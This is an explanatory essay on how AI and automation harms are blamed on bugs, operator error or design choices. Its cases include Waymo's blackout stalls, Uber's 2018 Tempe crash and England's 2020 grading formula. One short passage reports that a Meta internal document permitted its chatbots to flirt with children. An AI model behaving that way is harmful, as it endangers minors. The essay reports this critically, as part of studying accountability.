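# How AI incidents are explained: bugs, operator errors and design choices

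## What separates a bug from a design choice

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, the company behind it, the press, investigators and sometimes a court try to explain why. They usually say that the software had a bug, that the person using it made a mistake, that the situation was too rare for anyone to have planned for it, or that the system did what its makers had decided it should do. Much depends on which explanation people accept, because a company can patch a bug and carry on, but if the harm came from a decision, regulators, courts and victims can ask the people who made it why they didn't decide otherwise.

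It can be hard to tell a bug from a design choice, as it was after a power cut in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stalled at dark traffic lights. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority put the number of stalled cars at more than 1,500. Some of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

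Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) described the power outage as a "unique challenge". The company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but a car occasionally asks a remote employee to confirm that it may go. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late. Waymo said it had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. It did not attribute the delays to faulty code, and Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help that many cars at once and should have suspended the service sooner.

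### The terms

A bug is a fault that makes a system behave differently from how its builders intended. A design choice is a decision about how the system should work. Waymo's confirmation check was a design choice, but it would have been a bug if the cars had driven straight through dark junctions against their programming.

Many design choices are trade-offs, in which designers accept more of one problem to get less of another. For example, asking a human before crossing a dark junction makes a bad crossing less likely but a queue of waiting cars more likely.

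An edge case is a situation that someone describes as too rare or unusual for the designers to have planned for. The description deserves some suspicion because it confuses how often something happens with whether anyone could have foreseen it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's cars meeting "new and unexpected situations that they have no script to handle". A citywide blackout is unusual, but designers may still be able to foresee one.

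The remaining two terms concern the user. Operator error is a mistake by the person using or supervising the system when the harm occurred. Misuse is use for a purpose, or in a manner, that the maker has ruled out; the user means to do it, though usually without meaning the harm. Both can be accurate and still leave out half the story, since the design settles what a user is able to do. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson the lesson that operator error "is a product of the environment in which it occurs". One of Dobbe's cases is the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a truck crossing a Florida highway in May 2016 while the car's "Autopilot" feature was on. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The National Transportation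 Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, agreed that Brown had made errors. It also found that the car's design permitted long stretches of inattention and let the driver use the feature in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against. Nor had Tesla designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path, so the failure to brake was not a bug in the strict sense. (The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone".)

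Engineers have a more exact vocabulary that leads to the same division. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways a service can fail. It may not comply with its specification, the statement of what the system should do, or the specification may not adequately describe what the system was for. Only the first is a bug as defined above. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying a fault depends on someone's judgment. According to University of Pisa lecture slides on this taxonomy, people often recognise a deliberate, non-malicious fault as a fault only after the system has failed. A company that calls its own past decision a mistake may therefore be sincere.

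Programmers use the word "bug" loosely even when they have no harm to explain away. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2013) manually examined more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects. It found that 33.8% of the bug reports led to something other than a code fix, such as a new feature or updated documentation. Faulty code also seems to be a minor cause of deaths involving software. Teaching slides from Carnegie Mellon University, which cite a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council, attribute only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code, and most software-related failures to poorly understood requirements or usability problems. The 3% figure predates today's AI, so it is weak evidence about the share now.

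### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum pointed out in 1996 that the word "bug" could work as an excuse. Her essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* warned that nobody was answering for a growing number of harms, and named bugs as one of four barriers to accountability. Another is the problem of many hands: so many people and firms contribute to a system that no single one seems responsible for the harm. A third is that people blame the computer, although it has no intentions. The last is ownership without liability, the industry's habit of claiming strong property rights in its software while disclaiming responsibility for it in the licence terms.

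Nissenbaum used "bug" more broadly than the definition above, for errors of modelling and design as well as coding. Nissenbaum's argument rests on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person is to blame for a harm if their action caused it and the action was faulty. Calling an error an inevitable bug admits that the action caused the harm but denies that it was faulty. Because everyone agrees that large programs contain errors, which Nissenbaum called "natural hazards of any substantial system", people can easily treat any particular error as bad luck, and the harm as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

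Large programs will contain some errors, but this does not show that a particular error was inevitable, or that it had to reach a patient or a pedestrian. More testing might have caught it, or a backup mechanism might have contained it, and somebody decided how much of either to pay for. What counts as inevitable also changes. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which revisits the four barriers and has Nissenbaum as a co-author, points out that better debugging tools can make it negligent to leave in an error that was once unavoidable.

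### When everyone expects errors

A machine-learned model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, and nobody expects it to be right every time. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) explains that such a model has no specification in the traditional sense, which would determine whether the output for any given input is correct. Developers instead ask whether the model fits the problem well enough. They would be happy with 30% of answers right on some hard problems, while 99% would be mediocre on others.

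Bugs in machine-learning systems are hard even to define. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) quotes an earlier survey's definition of a machine-learning bug as an imperfection that causes a "discordance between the existing and required conditions". This definition works only if someone has stated the required conditions. Developers also usually fix these bugs by retraining the model on more data rather than by correcting code, so there may be no faulty line to point to afterwards.

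Cooper and colleagues think the excuse has become more plausible as a result. In 1996 a reader might have recognised talk of unavoidable bugs as a ploy, but statistical error really is part of machine learning. Experts even grow suspicious of a model that scores 100%, since it has probably fitted itself too closely to its training examples. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, the developers can reply that the system is as accurate as they promised. If accuracy in the clinic later drops well below 94%, they can call the drop a bug, even though the cause may be negligence or patients who differ from those in the training data. A developer can switch between the two replies, offering whichever one the critic has not yet rejected.

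One answer is that a margin of error results from human decisions, even when it is mathematically guaranteed. An example is Northpointe, a company whose risk-assessment tool for criminal justice was accused of racial bias. Northpointe defended the tool rather than blaming a mistake. It replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and that its tool showed no bias by one of them. Even if the mathematics is right, someone still has to choose which definition to use.

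Some evidence suggests that people can stop excusing a flaw as a built-in property of a model. Computer scientists could have accepted unfair discrimination as unavoidable in models that learn from biased data, but many instead set out to build training methods that reduce it, and came to expect others to do the same.

### A threshold with numbers

A hypothetical car illustrates the point about margins of error. Its detector gives each object ahead a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for objects that look more like a pedestrian. The car brakes when the score reaches a threshold set by the engineers. They test three thresholds on recordings of 10,000 pedestrians and 1,000,000 harmless objects, such as shadows and plastic bags.

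| Threshold | Pedestrians missed (of 10,000) | False stops (of 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 100 |

The model is the same in every row. False stops are dangerous too, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow can be hit from behind, so choosing a threshold above the lowest is not careless in itself. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 avoids 4,000 false stops and adds 30 misses, or about 133 false stops avoided for each extra miss. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids only 900 more false stops and adds 110 misses, or about eight for each extra miss.

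Suppose the team counts one missed pedestrian as C times as bad as one false stop and wants the lowest total harm, and suppose the recordings match the mix of objects on real roads. Then 0.8 is better than 0.5 only if C is below 900/110, or about 8.2. A team that ships 0.8 has in effect decided that missing a pedestrian is at most about eight times as bad as a false stop, even if nobody wrote that down.

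The car then hits someone the detector had scored at 0.74, below the threshold of 0.8. Failing to flag a person is an error in one sense, but the software worked as the engineers had set it to work, and at a threshold of 0.5 the car would have braked. Of the 150 misses at 0.8, 140 would not have happened at 0.3. The other ten pedestrians scored below 0.3, so all three settings would have missed them. Those misses have to be explained by the model, its training data or the decision to put it on the road at all.

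The same crash would be the result of a bug if the team had chosen a setting of 0.3 but the cars had gone out with 0.8 because of a mistake in a configuration file. The score, the log and the injury would be identical. Only the builders' intent would differ, and an outsider can't determine that from the crash alone. Establishing it takes design documents, test reports or the engineers' messages to one another.

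### Three questions for every case

Philosophers have a fairly settled view of when it makes sense to hold a person responsible. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists conditions that most theories share: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Together with the engineers' idea of a specification, these conditions suggest three questions to put to any incident:

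- Did the system depart from its specification?
- Did someone choose the relevant setting when an alternative existed?
- Was the harm foreseeable?

In the San Francisco blackout, the cars seem to have followed their specification. They stopped and asked, as Waymo had designed them to. The specification itself may still have been poor. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the jams expose a gap in the industry's standard, which has a name for the safe state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue but sets no minimum level of safety for that state.

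Somebody at Waymo chose the confirmation check. At a city hearing in March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, blamed both the scale of the blackout and "our system's cautious approach", The Voice of San Francisco reported. Jain also said that Waymo could now message the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This alternative may not have been ready in December, but suspending service earlier and adding remote staff needed no new technology. The number of remote staff is unknown. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the city the ratio of remote operators to cars.

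There is a fairly strong case that Waymo should have foreseen the problem. The company said its checks had worked "during smaller outages", so it had dealt with dark junctions before, and it could easily have seen that requests for help would grow with the number of cars and dark lights. Fortune reported that city transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of cases of robotaxis blocking traffic before California approved the commercial service in August 2023. San Francisco is also prone to earthquakes. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should make operators keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. All this makes "unique challenge" a weak defence, though it doesn't show that anyone at Waymo predicted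 1,500 stalled cars.

Sometimes the parties disagree about what the specification was. In 2025 the news agency Reuters obtained a Meta document of more than 200 pages whose rules allowed the company's chatbots to flirt with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report that Global News carried. Meta said the examples at issue "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", as quoted in Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations*. A chatbot that followed those examples would therefore have complied with one company document while violating another.

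Different parts of one incident can also have different explanations. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. It had bugs. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, counts two prominent software errors, along with a failed microswitch. Its designers had also chosen to give it fewer safety features than earlier versions. One operator had stopped paying attention to the error messages, but this is hard to put down to operator error alone, because the machine produced many cryptic messages and most had nothing to do with patient safety. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person, since each failing might not have been fatal without the others, so the software errors are only part of the explanation for the deaths.

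Product liability law in the United States makes a similar distinction, dividing defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design, as when one car out of thousands has a cracked brake line. It has a design defect when the design is unreasonably dangerous, even if the product matches its plans exactly, though courts differ on how to test for that. A failure to warn is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger. Software is hard to classify this way because a coding mistake appears in every copy and so looks like part of the design. The detector that its makers deliberately set to 0.8 is easier to classify. It matches its plans, so an injured pedestrian would have to argue that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate.

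## Uber's fatal test drive in Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She seems to have been the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The test car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left ample time to stop. How the software responded depended largely on rules that Uber's engineers had written. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

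### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which included radar, cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was doing about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone.

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of that kind of object. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

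| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
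| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road all this time. A few consecutive positions would have shown her heading for the car's lane, but each time the software relabeled her, it treated her as a new object with no earlier positions. It therefore assumed she was standing still or would move along her lane like ordinary traffic.

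When the software finally predicted a collision, Uber's emergency rules made it delay braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or Vasquez could take over. It gave her no warning during that second. After the delay, the rules allowed maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision. Braking within Uber's limit could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

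Uber's limit on braking mattered as well as the delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second pause began. Stopping from its speed at that moment would have taken about 27 metres at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, but only about 21 metres at the roughly 9 metres per second squared that Tempe police judged possible on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even an immediate emergency stop might have ended in a collision, though at a much lower speed.

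### Faults and choices

The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect in the Volvo. The wrong labels come closest to a fault, and the NTSB explains them in two slightly different ways. In one passage, the NTSB attributes them to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. In another, it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross there, and that identification is hard for any such system. Under the second explanation, the labels were the sort of error everyone expects during development, and what matters is how Uber had prepared for it.

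Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross in the middle of the block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course had them practise with motorised dummies. The NTSB does not record why the software left such crossings out of its predictions, though doing so presumably made the software simpler. It also does not record why the software dropped an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Perhaps the engineers distrusted the old measurements after a change, or perhaps nobody had thought about an object whose label kept changing. If nobody had, the rule was a design choice only in the sense that someone wrote it.

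Uber said it used the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Fortune (2019) quoted an early federal explanation that disabling automatic braking would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". This is a real trade-off, and the NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system under development. But the fear of false alarms is a weaker reason for Uber's decision that the car should not brake hard if the hazard was still there after the pause. Braking hard at that point could have made the crash less severe.

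Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber fixed the incompatibility before it resumed testing nine months after the crash, by changing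 its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority.

Uber's other choice was to cut the staff in each car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Previously, one person had watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber combined the jobs after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to take. The change allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television while driving.

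Uber had limited what the car would do in an emergency and relied on the operator to do the rest, while giving that operator more work and no longer assigning a second one. Any one of several changes might have saved Herzberg. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and found that the car would have recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. This was the company's own simulation, but it suggests that the crash had no single cause.

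### Police, press, prosecutors and investigators

The first official explanation attributed the crash to circumstances outside the car. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that it "would have been difficult to avoid this collision" with either a human or a computer driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows". Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*, reported that Moir had drawn on video from the car and noted that Herzberg was about 100 yards from a crosswalk. Moir then called the crash "unavoidable" in another interview.

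NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found it considerably brighter than it looked in the video. Four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer knew to look, so the test doesn't show what an ordinary driver would have noticed, but it does rule out the idea that darkness hid Herzberg until the last moment. In June, Moir's own department concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable" and sought a manslaughter charge against Vasquez. Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash* reported that Moir regretted the distraction her remarks had caused but did not apologise for them.

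By then much of the press had turned to the operator. Police had obtained records showing that Vasquez's phone was streaming an episode of the television show *The Voice*, and footage from inside the car showed her looking down. Five years later, Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* still opened with her phone. Coverage varied, however, and changed when investigators released more about the design. In November 2019 KPBS (2019) led with the software's failure to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian and with a braking system that was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Fortune reported the same week that Uber's testing unit had no standalone safety division. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) covered Vasquez's plea but also mentioned Uber's part, referring to the company's "series of development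 decisions".

Prosecutors considered Uber and Vasquez separately. Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk reviewed the evidence instead, as she explained in a letter to her Maricopa counterpart (Polk, 2019). She found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*) but wanted police to investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

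The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react, even allowing for the bend in the road, which might have kept a careful driver from seeing her at first. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly in a situation like Vasquez's. She needed to do so only because she was looking down until the final second, which left the car's late alert as her last chance.

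The NTSB concluded that the "probable cause" of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Tests had found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, and the Board thought the drug might have impaired her judgment.

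A reader of only the probable cause would get much the same story as from the newspapers that had concentrated on the phone. The detailed findings list the suppressed braking and the disabled Volvo system as things that increased the risk, but the summary covers them only indirectly, under "risk assessment". The NTSB does not assign blame, so this ranking is not a verdict on it. Still, if the Volvo's brakes would probably have prevented the death as surely as an attentive operator would have, it is hard to see from the physical evidence why the operator's inattention is the probable cause and the disabled system isn't. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, objected in an added statement to the word "accident", because the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He accused Uber of complacency for removing the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

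### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) took the term from the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming an operator who has little control protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody intended it.

The argument rests mainly on two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the operators the information they needed, so they misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped. Early headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers supervising automation. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the angle became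 extreme and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it. All 228 people aboard died. American coverage stressed the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine. Its operators largely escaped blame, in part because the overdoses became known slowly, after inquiries had already implicated the manufacturer. This makes the theory more precise by predicting that operators are most likely to be blamed right after a sudden, well-publicised accident. The evidence for how often this happens is weaker, because Elish works from a few accidents and selected headlines and doesn't count how coverage divided the blame.

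The Tempe crash fits the idea less well than it first appears to. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 were trying to control machines that gave them misleading information. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and wasn't looking at it. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but its records contradicted her. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She bore a real share of the responsibility. Moreover, Herzberg was the first person blamed, and the technology was not seen as faultless.

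The concept works better for what happened to everyone else's share. Vasquez did not write the rule that suppressed the brakes, switch off Volvo's system or decide that she should work alone, yet she was the only person to face criminal charges. (Elish herself, writing before the final report, counted the disabled Volvo braking among the "software failures". In the sense used here it was a design choice, and calling it a failure hides the people who made it.)

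Leveson's approach to operator error doesn't require choosing between blaming Vasquez and blaming Uber. As Dobbe explains, investigators are prone to hindsight bias: they look for what the operator did wrong and neglect what made sense to that person at the time. To reduce errors, an organisation has to change the operator's working environment. Research on automation supports this, finding that people monitor machines poorly and are less likely to notice a failure the more reliable the machine is. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the previous loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong.

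Uber had good reason to expect operators to be distracted. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though its managers seldom checked recordings from the in-car cameras. It fired nine and retrained nine. Midway through that period, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Streetsblog USA reported that the company later acknowledged it had underestimated how difficult the operators' task was.

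Vasquez streamed a show throughout the drive, breaking a rule she had learned in training. Boredom helps explain that but doesn't fully excuse it. Leveson's principle is more useful for preventing accidents than for dividing blame, because replacing Vasquez with another lone operator on the same route would have left most of the danger in place.

### What each account changed

Moir's explanation focused on pedestrians. After the crash, Tempe put up more signs against crossing and replaced a brick pattern on the central reservation with rocks. These changes were consistent with Moir's explanation, whatever the city's reasons for them. The bricks had looked like a path, so the road's design may also have contributed to Herzberg's error.

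Test operators learned to watch the road from the story about the phone and the prosecution that followed, but neither required Uber to change its software or staffing. The NTSB, by contrast, asked the federal road safety regulator to make developers submit safety assessments and to evaluate those assessments. It also urged Arizona to have experts review each company's plans before allowing tests. Arizona had not made this change when the report came out in November 2019, so another company could still have tested there as Uber had. But officials in Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, said the crash had significantly influenced their 2018 guidance, which asks for a second operator or enhanced training for tests above 25 mph.

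Uber made most of its changes before the NTSB finished its investigation. It stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two operators in each car and a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber now left Volvo's emergency braking on. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing mid-block, and braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

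The company removed the one-second pause too and reported no increase in false alarms. That result came from cars limited to 25 mph, so it doesn't show whether the original worry was justified at 45 mph. In 2020 Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE.

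## England's exam grades of 2020: a formula that worked as specified

When England replaced its school exams with calculated grades in 2020, officials recorded most of their decisions and many of the drawbacks they expected, whereas investigators of the Uber crash had to work out which decisions lay behind the car's behaviour. The formula was a simple statistical model, made up of tables of past results and arithmetic that would fit in a spreadsheet. It lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. The government abandoned it within days, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm".

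### Why Ofqual used a formula

Pupils in England take A-levels at about 18. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail, and universities use them to decide whom to admit. In March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had advised holding them with social distancing. Its second choice was to delay them, and its third was to use calculated grades, as its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020).

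In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual's chief regulator that grades should follow "a similar profile to that in previous years" as far as possible, and left the method to Ofqual. Two weeks later, Ofqual (2020) replied that it would consult on the principles before making its choices.

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. It expected to trust the rankings more than the grades. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, earlier research had found that about a third of teachers' grade estimates were too high and a sixth too low, but that teachers were good at ranking pupils. The grades teachers submitted would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 25.2% to 37.7% in one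 year.

This could happen even if teachers were honest. Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. A teacher can reasonably call each of them an A-grade pupil, but in a normal year about 200 would do badly in the exam and get a B. Ofqual wanted the 2020 results to include the usual number of these lower grades, but had no exam to show which pupils should get them.

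### The formula and a worked example

For each subject at each school, Ofqual calculated the share of pupils who should get a given grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in recent years (2017 to 2019 for most A-levels). The terms q and p adjust for ability, using results from GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. Ofqual worked out what share of the 2020 pupils would reach the grade if they did as well as pupils with similar GCSEs nationally (q), and did the same for the school's earlier pupils (p). The term r is the proportion of pupils with GCSE records in 2020 or in the earlier years, whichever is lower, so the adjustment shrinks when records are missing.

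Ofqual then gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. The grades that teachers had proposed appear nowhere in the formula.

Suppose a school has 20 pupils taking A-level biology and had 60 over the previous three years, none of whom got an A. All have GCSE records, so r is 1. This year's best pupil, Maya, has much stronger GCSEs than her classmates, who resemble the school's earlier pupils. Her teachers expect her to get an A.

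| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Earlier pupils, expected (p) | This year's pupils, expected (q) | Formula (P) | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 4% | 6% | 2% | 0.4, rounded to 0 |
| B | 15% | 17% | 20% | 18% | 3.6, rounded to 4 |
| C | 45% | 46% | 48% | 47% | 9.4, rounded to 9 |
| D | 80% | 79% | 80% | 81% | 16.2, rounded to 16 |
| E | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 19 |

Maya gets a B. Her GCSEs count, but she is only one of 20 pupils in the class. If 45% of pupils with GCSEs like hers get an A nationally, compared with 4% of pupils like her classmates, she raises the class's expected share of As by about two percentage points. That is 0.4 of a pupil, which rounds to zero. At the bottom of the class, one pupil fails because 5% of earlier pupils did.

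Now move the same 20 pupils to a school where 10% of earlier pupils got an A with the same GCSEs. The formula gives 12%, or 2.4 pupils, so Maya gets her A and so does the pupil ranked below her. (In a last step, Ofqual adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could move pupils close to a boundary. The example leaves that out.)

Ofqual decided not to make allowance for schools that were improving. Only 0.8% of schools had raised their GCSE results by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016, so it judged that past improvement was a poor guide to future improvement. This was a sensible reason for a national model, but it did not help pupils at the schools that were exceptions.

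### Small classes and independent schools

A few past results are too little to predict from, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in the 2020 class and the number of past pupils, an average that is closer to the smaller number. If the mean was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the formula applied in full, and in between Ofqual blended the two. A class of eight with 24 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 30%. A class of three with nine past pupils has a harmonic mean of 4.5, so the teachers' grades stand, and Maya would have kept her A in such a class.

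Because teachers' grades were generous, the exception favoured pupils in small classes. Ofqual knew this and modelled the effect using 2019 data, assuming that teachers would put 30% of pupils one grade too high. Thresholds of 1 and 10 would have added 0.43 percentage points to the national share of A and A* grades, 5 and 15, the pair Ofqual chose, would have added 0.89, and 10 and 20 would have added 1.51. Ofqual also considered marking larger classes down further to cancel out the generosity, but decided this would be unfair to the pupils in them.

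Fee-charging independent schools, which tend to have small classes, gained most. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points on 2019, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor admitted that Ofqual "knew about this" but had found no solution. He added that the process still gave independent schools less of an advantage than using teachers' grades everywhere would have. That can be true even though their lead over comprehensives grew by 2.7 points, because that growth is measured against 2019 results, not teachers' grades.

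The small-class rule also helps explain results that looked like bugs. An exam board complained of pupils who got, for example, a D in maths and an A in further maths, the harder subject. Among pupils taking both, the share who did better in further maths rose from 0.2% in 2019 to 3.1% in 2020. Further maths classes are often small, so many pupils had a teacher's grade in one subject and a calculated grade in the other.

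### The results and the reversal

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1% were lower than the teachers had proposed, nearly all by one grade. Another 58.7% were unchanged and 2.2% were higher. Overall results still rose slightly, with the share of A and A* grades 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, so the formula came fairly close to what Williamson had asked for.

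Scotland had already withdrawn a similar model by then. Williamson responded by promising that pupils in England could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August and took them down that night after Williamson objected. On Sunday evening it decided that using teachers' grades was the only solution, and the government announced the change on Monday. The final share of A and A* grades was 13 percentage points higher than in previous years (Stacey, 2020, *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*).

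### Was there a fairer method?

Any method had to balance limiting grade inflation against being fair to individual pupils. Ofqual's report acknowledged that giving many pupils grades that were too low would do more damage than giving them grades that were too high, and that this might justify generous results. It weighed this against Williamson's instruction, the interests of pupils applying to university in other years, and universities' reliance on stable results. Using teachers' grades was also unfair to some pupils, because those with strict teachers lost out to those with generous ones. By September, David Simmonds, an MP on the Education Committee, was getting more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results.

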